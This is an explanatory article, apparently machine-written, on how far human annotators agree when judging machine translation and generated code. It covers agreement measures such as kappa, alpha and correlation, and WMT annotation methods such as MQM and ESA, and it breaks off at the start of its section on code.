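# Human disagreement as a limit on automatic evaluation in machine translation and code generation

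## How automatic judges are checked against people, and how agreement is measured

In automatic evaluation, one program scores another program's output. Developers of machine translation and code generation systems depend on it because they change their systems far more often than they can ask people to evaluate them. The scoring program, or automatic judge, may be a formula that counts matching words, a neural network or a general-purpose language model with a prompt. Researchers check how far they can trust a judge by comparing its scores with the judgments of human annotators, who score, rank or mark errors in the same outputs. Annotators disagree with one another, which complicates the comparison.

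Suppose a translation system turns "Can you send me the file?" into German as "Können Sie mir die Datei schicken?" and two professional translators check it. The lenient one finds no errors and takes off no points. The strict one sees from the rest of the thread that the message is between close colleagues, who would use the informal *du* rather than the formal *Sie*, and takes off five points for a major error. Now suppose a language model writes a function that correctly averages any non-empty list of numbers but crashes on an empty one. A lenient reviewer gives it 5 out of 5 because the request never mentioned empty lists. A strict reviewer gives it 2 because real programs often encounter them. An automatic judge takes five points off the translation and gives the function a 2, matching the strict scores in both cases.

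In both cases the judge's score matches that of one competent person and contradicts that of another. The lenient annotators may have missed something, the strict annotators and the judge may have applied a standard that nobody had set, or the instructions may have allowed both answers. The scores would be the same in each case, so other evidence is needed to determine who, if anyone, made an error.

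### The pooled label

Researchers usually check a judge on a whole set of outputs rather than trying to settle such cases one by one. They have several people rate each output and combine the ratings into one reference answer, the pooled label. They then run the judge on the same outputs and compute how closely its scores match the pooled labels. If the two reviewers of the averaging function are the only raters and the researchers take the mean, the pooled label is 3.5. The judge's score of 2 is then off by 1.5 points, as either reviewer's own score would be.

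A majority vote is a good way to combine several people's verdicts, such as accept or reject, and a mean or median suits scores. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares a language model with the median expert rating. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of public commentary on AI harms, two annotators instead worked separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed on one answer for each item. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan Team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale from 0 to 100, asked translation experts to revise the scores, and averaged the results.

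Averaging several annotators' scores makes the reference score less noisy. In the Hunyuan team's data, the ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of 15.57 points on average. If annotators err independently, the mean of ten such scores has a standard error of only about five points. But the mean hides disagreement. Four reviewers who give a function 5, 5, 1 and 1 produce the same mean as four who all give it 3. An automatic judge that answers 3 is scored as fully correct in both cases, even though no reviewer in the first group gave a 3.

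Some published comparisons use a single human score for each translation rather than a pool. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly public comparison of translation judges. For most languages in the 2025 round, the organisers collected two human scores for each translation. The second set arrived too late for the full analysis, so most of the results reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) use only the first. If the *Sie* example had been scored this way, a judge that agreed with the annotator left out would have lost credit.

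Annotation methods also differ in how each annotator scores a translation. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error by type and severity, and a formula computes the score. Commonly, a major error counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1 and a small punctuation error for 0.1, so two annotators who mark the same error but disagree on whether it is major or minor usually differ by 4 points. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark the severity of each error but not its type, then score the translation themselves on a slider from 0 to 100. In the WMT guidance, 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect".

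### What the judges are

The oldest automatic judges of translation compare surface text. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and chrF does the same with characters. Both need little computation, but they give lower scores to correct translations that use different words from the reference. Developers train neural metrics such as COMET on past human ratings, so these metrics can credit a paraphrase, though they often do worse on languages and subjects missing from their training data. Since 2023, researchers have also prompted general language models to grade translations without training them for the task, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) recounts. Many of these newer judges work from the source text, without a reference translation.

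Code can also be checked by running it. A unit test calls the function with a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The result is repeatable and doesn't depend on how the code is worded, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. The averaging function passes any set of tests that lacks an empty list and fails once someone adds one, so here too the outcome depends on a person's view of what the function should do. Tests also reveal little about whether code is readable or easy to change. Researchers assess those qualities with human reviewers, similarity metrics that compare the code's text with a reference solution, and language models that grade the text from a prompt.

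### Scoring one output and ranking whole systems

A translator deciding which sentences to repair needs an automatic judge to score each one correctly. A developer choosing between two translation systems only needs the judge to put their average scores in the right order, which is much easier when its errors are random. If the judge's score for a typical translation is off by 15 points, in either direction and independently each time, its average over 400 translations is off by about 0.75 points. Averaging does not reduce a consistent error, such as overrating one system's style.

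A judge can outperform others at ranking systems but do worse than them at scoring single translations. In the 2025 WMT comparison, over the 14 language pairs with reference translations, the language model GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 at ranking systems, the highest of any judge. On single translations it scored 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, a character-matching formula from 2015. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest harder source texts, longer segments (the stretches of text that annotators score as one unit) and a wider mix of languages as possible reasons.

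A year later, language-model judges had taken the lead at both levels. WMT (2026) had annotators score three translations of the same text side by side, a variant called contrastive ESA. According to the official results reproduced in *Hy-MT3*, the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.924 on systems and 0.736 on single translations, against 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF. The rise from 0.489 to 0.736 is not a reliable measure of the improvement, because the organisers had also changed the measure for single translations and the way annotators worked.

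Another weakness of system-level figures is that they often rest on very few data points. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, had three people per language rate 50 sentences on five-point scales and averaged the ratings for each of three translation systems. Three systems can be ranked without ties in only six ways, so the rank correlation between two rankings can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A perfect 1 occurs by chance one time in six.

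### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators, or an annotator and a judge, give the same label. It is easy to understand but does not account for agreement by chance. Two reviewers who each independently accept 90% of patches (proposed changes to a program) at random will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that luck:

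κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if both annotators kept their own overall label frequencies but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Researchers can choose a penalty that grows in proportion to the gap between ratings or with the square of the gap. Adjovi and colleagues chose the proportional penalty for their five-point ratings, while *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* uses the squared one.

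Both forms of kappa compare two annotators at a time. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of them, copes with gaps where some people skipped some items, and works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole data set regardless of item. For labels, the disagreement between two ratings is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it is usually the squared difference. With two annotators and plain labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa only when the annotators' label frequencies are similar, because alpha calculates chance agreement from their pooled frequencies, as the older coefficient Scott's pi does. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, is therefore slightly inaccurate when it equates alpha with kappa in this case.

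When annotators mark stretches of text, as in MQM and ESA, they have no fixed list of items to agree on. Researchers then treat one annotator's marks as the answer key and compute F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the second annotator's marks that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key that the second annotator found). The score depends heavily on whether a partial overlap counts as a match.

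### Correlation and ranking accuracy

Correlation coefficients measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r divides the covariance of the two sets by the product of their standard deviations, and reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. A few extreme items can change it greatly. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs of items that are in the same order in both sets, subtracts the number in opposite orders, and, if there are no ties, divides by the total number of pairs. With ties, the common version, tau-b, divides instead by the geometric mean of the number of pairs with different scores in the first set and the number with different scores in the second.

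Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the human scores do. Without ties, it carries the same information as Kendall's tau, because accuracy equals (τ + 1) / 2. An accuracy of 0.75, for example, corresponds to a tau of 0.5. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a tau of 0 on average. Like the rank correlations, plain ranking accuracy gives a small difference between two translations the same weight as a large one.

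A constant difference in severity between annotators doesn't affect these correlation coefficients, but it lowers kappa sharply. If one annotator scores six translations 5, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 3, and a harsher colleague scores each one point lower, Pearson's r, Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's tau-b all equal 1, while percent agreement is 0. Each annotator uses each of three labels a third of the time, and they have two labels in common, so chance agreement is 2/9 and kappa is −0.29, below the 0 expected by chance. Weighted kappa is 0.18 with penalties proportional to the difference in scores and 0.57 with squared penalties, and alpha with squared distances is 0.50.

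Which of these numbers is right depends on what the scores are for. The colleague's harshness doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know which translation is better. But a company that publishes any translation with a score of 4 or more would publish four of the six using one annotator's scores and two using the other's. Almaghout and colleagues choose alpha over correlation because they want to know whether annotators agree on the quality of the translations as well as on their order.

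WMT's measures refine ranking accuracy and correlation. To check how well a judge ranks systems, the organisers use soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, they compute one p-value from the human scores and another from the judge's scores. Each p-value expresses how sure one can be that system A beats system B. The judge receives 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the p-value is 0.5 from the human scores, which leaves open which system is better, and 0.02 from the judge's scores, the judge receives 0.52. Plain accuracy would have given it 0 or 1.

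For single translations, the 2025 organisers compared only translations of the same source text, so that a judge could gain nothing by guessing which texts were hard to translate. They also gave credit for ties, treating a judge's scores as tied when they differed by less than a threshold. The 2026 round moved to pairwise difference Pearson, the subject of *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025). For each pair of translations of the same text, this measure takes the difference between the judge's scores and the difference between the human scores. It then correlates these differences over the whole test, so their size counts again.

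The organisers include a dummy judge that receives the source text but never the translation. In 2025 it scored 0.509 for systems and 0.193 for single translations. A judge can therefore reach these scores without any information about translation quality, so GPT-4.1's scores of 0.849 and 0.489 should be compared with them.

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

Even within one measure, the coefficient depends on the mix of items. For example, two reviewers might both accept 85 of 100 patches, both reject 5, and split on the other 10, with each rejecting five that the other accepts. Each has then accepted 90 and rejected 10, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If, in another batch of 100, they both accept 45, both reject 45, and again split evenly on 10, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80, although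 they still agree on 90 patches.

The table shows these two batches alongside the six translations. The last row gives Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and that Gwet designed to stay steady when one label dominates.

| Measure | Six translations, one annotator a point harsher | 100 patches: 85 accepted, 5 rejected, 10 split | 100 patches: 45 accepted, 45 rejected, 10 split |
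|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa, squared penalties | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall (tau-b) correlation | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | −0.22 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Batches dominated by one label are common in practice, and they can reduce kappa to zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports a kappa of 0.000 where one of the two annotators gave every item the dominant label. The formula guarantees this result whenever one annotator uses a single label, because observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the share of items to which the other annotator gives that label. The numerator is therefore zero even when the two agree on 99% of items. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this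 reason. On one of its sets, the annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items, and if the only rare label either of them gave was on the remaining item, kappa would be exactly 0. Alpha has the same problem, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) prints raw agreement next to both coefficients.

Some researchers interpret a low kappa as real disagreement rather than an artefact. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had three language models label the same answers, and for one category nearly every label was "False". Percent agreement was high and kappa was low, much as in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, but *Statistically Significant Results* concludes that the models really do disagree about which answers deserve the rare label.

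The patch counts suggest that either reading can be correct. In the lopsided batch, the reviewers agreed on 5 of the 15 patches that drew at least one rejection, or a third. In the even batch, they agreed on 45 of 55, or 82%. A team that relies on review to catch bad code should care about the one-third agreement in the lopsided batch and treat its kappa of 0.44 as a fair warning. A team that wants to know how often a second reviewer would change the outcome can use the 90% overall agreement. Both teams can find what they need if a paper reports the counts as well as the coefficient.

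Comparisons between papers, or between a judge and its annotators within one paper, therefore need the same measure, the same scale and a similar mix of items. A judge's Pearson correlation of 0.6 with a pooled label does not show that it outperforms annotators with a kappa of 0.4, because the two numbers are on different scales. Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling on what a program can reach, a claim that Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reject in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

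The verbal labels that often accompany these figures add little. The most popular set comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". On this scale, the two reviewers of the lopsided batch are in "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out. Mary McHugh, writing for clinical laboratories, thought the labels too generous, and on McHugh's scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out, a kappa of 0.44 is "weak". The thresholds for acceptable agreement also vary. Almaghout and colleagues use an alpha of 0.667 as the threshold for tentative agreement, while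 *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* gives 0.60 as an industry standard for kappa, with a footnote that many texts require 0.80. James mentions a proposal to drop universal cut-offs and instead repeat the annotation, using the repeat as the basis for comparison.

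## How far translation annotators agree

Much of the evidence on agreement between translation annotators comes from WMT's annual campaigns and from studies that reuse their data. WMT has changed its annotation method several times since its first campaign in 2006, to get judgments consistent enough to rank systems and cheap enough to collect every year.

### Five-point scales, rankings and Direct Assessment

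At WMT in 2006 and 2007, annotators from the participating teams gave each translation two marks on a five-point scale, one for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and one for fluency (how well it read). Two people can see the same faults and still give different marks because they interpret such scales differently. From 2008 to 2016, WMT instead asked annotators to rank competing translations of the same text by quality. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking took less effort and produced better agreement than adequacy and fluency scores. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best translation is good.

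In 2017, WMT replaced ranking with Direct Assessment. An annotator reads one translation beside the source text, or beside a human reference translation if they don't know the source language, and gives the translation a single score from 0 to 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces the change to two findings. Graham and colleagues (2013) reported that annotators were more consistent on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one. Bojar and colleagues (2016) reported that fluency scores correlated with adequacy scores, so WMT dropped the separate fluency score.

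WMT also corrected for differences in annotators' severity by subtracting each annotator's mean from that person's scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A 70 from someone who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 counts the same as a 40 from someone who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20. The correction cannot remove disagreement about particular translations. Graham and colleagues concluded in 2015 that a dependable score for one translation requires at least 15 crowd ratings, as Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. In 2020, after discarding ratings that failed its quality checks, WMT had an average of 0.47 ratings per segment for English to German and 0.86 for Chinese to English. Such sparse ratings can still be used to rank systems, but not to score a single translation reliably.

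In 2022, WMT added fuller descriptions to points on the scale, which raised agreement somewhat. But Kocmi and colleagues describe agreement as low both for this version and for MQM, a more expensive alternative.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

In Freitag and colleagues' version of MQM, the annotator reads a document's segments in order and highlights the exact words that are wrong. The error categories have two levels, as in "accuracy/mistranslation" and "fluency/register". Major errors are real mistakes, minor errors are small imperfections, and neutral errors are matters of personal opinion that carry no penalty. The annotator marks at most five errors per segment. If a translation is too garbled to identify separate errors, the annotator marks the whole segment as a "non-translation", which carries a penalty of 25 points, the same as five major errors.

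These instructions settle part of the dispute over *Sie* and *du*. Annotators must mark wording that is wrong in the document at hand, even if it might be acceptable elsewhere, so the lenient translator, who deducted no points, would have broken the rules. The instructions don't specify whether the formal pronoun is a major or a minor error.

Early users of MQM found only moderate agreement. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*, a 2017 study of English to Croatian, reports an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.51, with most error types between 0.35 and 0.55. The same group extended the work in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) and reported kappas from 0.49 to 0.53, depending on the translation system. Both papers call MQM "notorious" for low agreement, even though they measured it fairly leniently,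 by whether annotators reported the same type of error in the same sentence, regardless of severity or the exact words marked.

### Professional translators re-annotate the WMT 2020 systems

Freitag and colleagues wanted to know whether WMT's inexpensive ratings had ranked the 2020 systems correctly. They chose ten German translations of each of 1,418 English segments, including three by humans, and ten English translations of each of 2,000 Chinese segments, including two by humans. Six professional translators per language pair annotated the translations using MQM and could see the whole document. Three of the six annotated each document, each judging all ten translations.

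For comparison, a separate group of six professionals per language pair rated the same translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors. Crowd workers did the same. MQM cost about three times as much as either set of ratings.

To compare agreement under the two methods, the researchers sorted MQM scores into seven bins, matching the seven points of the plain rating scale. They then measured agreement between pairs of annotators but did not name the coefficient they used. For English to German, average agreement was 0.58 with MQM and 0.30 with plain ratings. For Chinese to English, it was 0.41 with MQM and 0.17 with plain ratings. Agreement varied much more from pair to pair under plain ratings. For Chinese to English, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.52, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 under MQM.

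Part of MQM's advantage may come from the bins. A score of 0 has its own bin, and all scores above 0 and up to 5 share the next. If one annotator calls the *Sie* error minor and another calls it major, they therefore count as agreeing, but an annotator who marks only a misplaced comma counts as disagreeing with one who marks nothing. Kocmi and colleagues object that results from binned scores depend on where researchers draw the boundaries, and that binning favours methods whose scores already take only a few values.

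The MQM annotators also differed in severity. For English to German, average penalties ranged from 1.69 points per segment for the most lenient annotator to 2.45 for the strictest. For Chinese to English, they ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. All six annotators rated similar amounts of output from every system, so the mix of systems is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The new annotations changed the rankings considerably. The table shows the ranks of the five human translations and of two machine systems whose ranks changed a lot. For "Human-P", linguists paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could.

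| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German, eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Chinese to English, Human-A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, Human-B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
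| Chinese to English, DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers did not, although they used the same scale as one of the professional groups, which suggests that expertise explains the difference. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check, which would explain why they rated the free paraphrase so low.

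Expertise doesn't explain everything, however, because crowd workers using the 0-to-6 scale also moved DiDi NLP from second place to ninth. WMT's Chinese-to-English annotators had compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese original, and had seen different documents for different systems. Either difference could have affected WMT's ranking.

Much of the change in the rankings also came from the human translations. For English to German, the WMT and MQM rankings agree on the order of 14 of the 21 pairs of machine systems, and for Chinese to English on 18 of 28. That is about two thirds in each case, compared with the half expected by chance. The WMT ranking was therefore a weak guide for choosing between machine systems, but it did not generally put them in the wrong order.

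The two professional groups ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but Kendall's tau between their scores on single segments was only about 0.5. Even the MQM ranking depended on which segments were in the test. When the researchers drew 10,000 new test sets at random from the same annotated segments, all ten systems kept their exact order in 39% of the sets for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English.

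### Error Span Annotation

Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA to keep MQM's error marking without requiring specialists who know MQM's error categories. To report missing content, the annotator marks a special tag at the end of the text. All the marks stay visible while the annotator chooses a score, and an annotator who marked one awkward construction in two places does not have to deduct for it twice.

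The test used English-to-German translations from WMT 2023, by twelve systems and one human. Eight bilingual annotators did a first round of ESA, and ten translators did a second. Ten trained MQM annotators did a new round of MQM, which the researchers compared with WMT's existing MQM annotations. To measure intra-annotator agreement, the researchers asked the same people to repeat the work two months later.

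| Measure on single segments | ESA, different annotators | MQM, different annotators | ESA, same annotator | MQM, same annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kendall's tau-c | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Recall of segments with any marked error | 67% | 40% | 70% | 62% |
| Recall of segments with a major error | 85% | 63% | 83% | 82% |

Kendall's tau-c is a version of tau for scores with different scales and many ties. Recall here is the share of segments with an error marked in one annotation that also have an error marked in the other.

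The paper concludes that ESA yields higher agreement than MQM, both between different annotators and between one annotator's repeated ratings. In one of its results, however, MQM annotators reproduced their own ranking of segments better than ESA annotators did (0.21 against 0.15). The setup also favoured ESA in the comparison between annotators, because both ESA rounds used the same interface, while the MQM rounds used different interfaces and showed the translations in a different order. Both groups of MQM annotators were professionals, but WMT's group marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new group marked 0.53. The ESA groups were closer, at 0.45 and 1.00.

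Disagreement about segments barely affected the ranking of systems. ESA and the new MQM round each put 74 of the 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order as WMT's MQM annotations, although their Kendall's tau-c with those annotations on single segments was between 0.19 and 0.25.

The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, and MQM annotators in 78%. Some disagreement must therefore come from inattention, since the damaged version is worse by any reasonable standard. A typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM.

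### Whether a second evaluation would give the same ranking

If annotators differ in severity, a system's rank can depend on who judged it. Suppose two systems are equally good, but a lenient annotator takes off 1.5 points per segment on average and a strict one takes off 2.5. If the lenient annotator judges 70% of the first system's translations and 30% of the second's, and the strict one judges the rest, the average penalties are 1.8 and 2.2. In the English-to-German data that Riley and colleagues collected, nine systems had average penalties between 1.05 and 1.44, so a gap of 0.4 caused only by who judged which translations could move a system past all the others in that group.

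To find out how best to distribute annotation work, the researchers had professional translators annotate 181 documents from WMT 2022 with MQM. Seven people covered English to German and six covered English to Chinese, with three annotating each document. Kendall's tau between two annotators' rankings of the systems on a single document averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When the researchers ranked the systems on all the documents the two annotators shared, tau rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Annotators working on Chinese agreed less than those working on German about individual documents, but more about the systems overall.

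Because every item had three annotations, the researchers could simulate many smaller evaluations by choosing which annotator's scores to use for each item. They then compared the simulated evaluations in pairs. A pair passed if the second evaluation kept the same order for every two systems that differed significantly in the first, even if the difference in the second wasn't statistically significant. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs that passed.

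The largest gain came from giving all the translations of a document to the same annotator. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations freely. An annotator who is harsh, or who has strong views about something like the style of news reports, then penalises every system alike. Standardising each annotator's scores helped most when the researchers had not grouped the translations this way.

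Dividing the work equally among annotators gave more stable rankings for German, but for Chinese it was better to have a few people do most of the annotation. Riley and colleagues link this difference to the agreement figures. The Chinese annotators disagreed about documents but ended up with similar overall rankings, so any one of them, given enough documents, would produce much the same result. The researchers still recommend dividing the work equally, along with clear instructions and training to reduce the disagreement about documents.

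For a fixed budget, annotating many documents once gave more stable rankings than annotating half as many twice. This suits developers who want to rank systems, but it makes it harder to test an automatic judge on single translations. Each translation has only one annotator, so researchers can neither pool labels nor measure agreement.

### Agreement in the 2025 and 2026 campaigns

WMT's 2025 campaign used ESA for 14 language pairs. To measure agreement, the organisers gave every annotator of a language pair the same hour-long set of translations in addition to their other work. They computed the Pearson correlation between each pair of annotators. Two language pairs had only one annotator, so there are correlations for only the other 12. The table's last column shows the gap between the highest and lowest average scores in each language pair's official ranking, counting the human translation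 as a system.

| Language pair | Annotators | Pearson correlation | Gap between best and worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3 paid crowd workers | 0.96 | 77.6 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 4 paid crowd workers | 0.85 | 93.2 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 paid translators | 0.69 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 2 paid crowd workers | 0.64 | 10.5 |
| English to Serbian | 4 paid crowd workers | 0.57 | 52.4 |
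| English to Estonian | 8 professional translators | 0.53 | 50.7 |
| English to Italian | 7 in-house annotators | 0.51 | 26.0 |
| English to Russian | 6 paid crowd workers | 0.36 | 27.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 7 linguists, researchers and students | 0.35 | 12.8 |
| English to Japanese | 40 translators and linguists | 0.28 | 21.4 |
| English to Chinese | 39 translators and linguists | 0.23 | 17.9 |
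| English to Maasai | 4 paid crowd workers | 0.17 | 9.3 |

Agreement was usually higher where the systems differed more in quality. The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.77, and the clearest exception, English to Ukrainian, had only two annotators. Agreement was nearly perfect for Egyptian Arabic, probably because the systems were easy to tell apart. Many wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and nine of the 19 averaged less than 4 points out of 100. For Maasai, almost every score was close to zero, and even the human translation averaged only 9.6, so there was little variation to agree about.

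High agreement in this table does not show that annotators worked carefully. The Serbian annotations had a correlation of 0.57, twice that of the professionals working on Japanese. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation examined them and found that annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. When a system used the Latin alphabet instead of the Cyrillic that WMT had asked for, annotators sometimes marked every word as wrong, but their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90.

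For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system entered except obviously bad outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. Including weaker systems should widen the range of quality, which should raise the correlations between annotators even if the annotators are no more careful than before.

The 2026 campaign also moved to contrastive ESA, the side-by-side method. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the method with professional translators on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT 2025. They measured agreement as the average difference between two scores for the same translation, on the scale from 0 to 100.

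The researchers first improved ordinary ESA by restricting scores to steps of five points and describing each range in more detail. A score from 65 to 80, for example, meant that the translation needed only light proofreading. With one translation on the screen, these changes reduced the average difference between annotators from 15.9 points to 13.4. In a larger test with other annotators and more systems, the difference was 20.0 points with one translation on the screen and 17.0 with three. Showing three at once also cut the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54.

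The same method, with one translation on the screen, gave 13.4 points in one test and 20.0 in the other. This gap is larger than either of the researchers' improvements, and they attribute it to the different annotators and systems. Anyone comparing annotation methods across separate studies could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the methods.

Annotators' scores were much closer to their own earlier scores than to one another's. When a translation appeared twice, the same annotator's two scores differed by 5 to 6 points in the smaller test and by 8 to 14 in the larger one. These figures may overstate annotators' consistency, because the duplicates appeared in the same campaign and annotators could go back and change earlier answers. But in the ESA study, where annotators repeated the work after two months, their new scores correlated less with their earlier ones (0.40)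 than the two groups' scores did with each other (0.48).

### Why the figures differ so much

Annotators find it harder to agree on where an error is than on how good a translation is. When Kocmi and colleagues compared the marks that the same MQM annotators made two months apart, only 29% overlapped by even one character, and 12% also matched in severity and category. Between the two MQM groups, 50% overlapped, but the figure is higher mainly because WMT's annotators had marked much more text. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports 59% overlap among three ESA annotations of the same translations and calls the agreement reasonably good.

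Overlap also depends on whose marks serve as the answer key. The ESA annotators found 29% of the errors in WMT's MQM annotations, while those MQM annotations covered 93% of the errors the ESA annotators marked. The calculation inflates both percentages by counting a segment as fully covered when the answer key has no marks in it. The 93% is inflated more because the ESA annotators left many segments unmarked.

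It is easier to rank systems than to do either task because random disagreements average out over many segments. In the English-to-Chinese data of Riley and colleagues, the rise from 0.29 to 0.85 comes only from basing each ranking on more text, since the annotators, translations and marks are the same.

The range of quality matters because a correlation compares the differences between translations with the noise in the scores. Suppose each annotator's score is the translation's quality plus independent random noise. The expected correlation between two annotators is then

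r = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of quality across the translations and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15 points and quality one of 30, the correlation is 900 / (900 + 225) = 0.80. If only strong systems remain and the standard deviation of quality falls to 10 points, the same annotators with the same noise reach only 100 / (100 + 225) = 0.31.

Annotators look less reliable when the translation systems they score are good. In the test of contrastive ESA with three translations on the screen, the six best sets of translations had average scores between 77.1 and 83.2. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average, almost three times the 6.1-point gap between the first and sixth sets.

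The choice of annotators has a less predictable effect. Castilho and colleagues found in 2017 that crowd workers tend to overlook subtle errors that professional translators notice. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd evaluation used older, weaker systems, and that their results may not hold for better ones. When most translations contain obvious errors, an untrained reader can rank them sensibly. But professionals don't share a single standard either, since one of the two MQM groups marked seven times as many errors as the other. A group's level of agreement also doesn't show whether it is judging the right thing, because crowd workers who all prefer literal translations will agree with one another.

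The table gives typical ranges from these studies, separately for each measure and task.

| Measure | What the annotators agreed on | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | MQM error types in a sentence | mostly 0.35 to 0.55 | *Fine-grained human evaluation* |
| Agreement on seven bins | MQM scores of single segments | 0.41 to 0.58 | Freitag and colleagues |
| Agreement on seven points | Professionals' plain ratings of single segments | 0.17 to 0.30 | Freitag and colleagues |
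| Pearson correlation | MQM scores of single segments | 0.28 | Kocmi and colleagues |
| Pearson correlation | ESA scores of single segments | 0.17 to 0.96, mostly 0.2 to 0.7 | Kocmi and colleagues; WMT's 2025 campaign |
| Average difference, scale of 0 to 100 | ESA and contrastive ESA scores of single segments | 13 to 20 points | Zouhar and colleagues |
| Overlap of marked text | Location of errors, MQM and ESA | 50% to 59% | Kocmi and colleagues; *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* |
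| Overlap of marked text | Location, severity and category of errors, MQM | 10% | Kocmi and colleagues |
| Kendall's tau | Ranking of systems on one document, MQM | 0.29 to 0.40 | Riley and colleagues |
| Kendall's tau | Ranking of systems on all shared documents, MQM | 0.69 to 0.85 | Riley and colleagues |

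## How far programmers agree about generated code

Researchers can run code but not translations, yet they still collect human judgments of code because many tasks have no tests and tests don't measure every aspect of quality.

### Why people grade code that a computer can run

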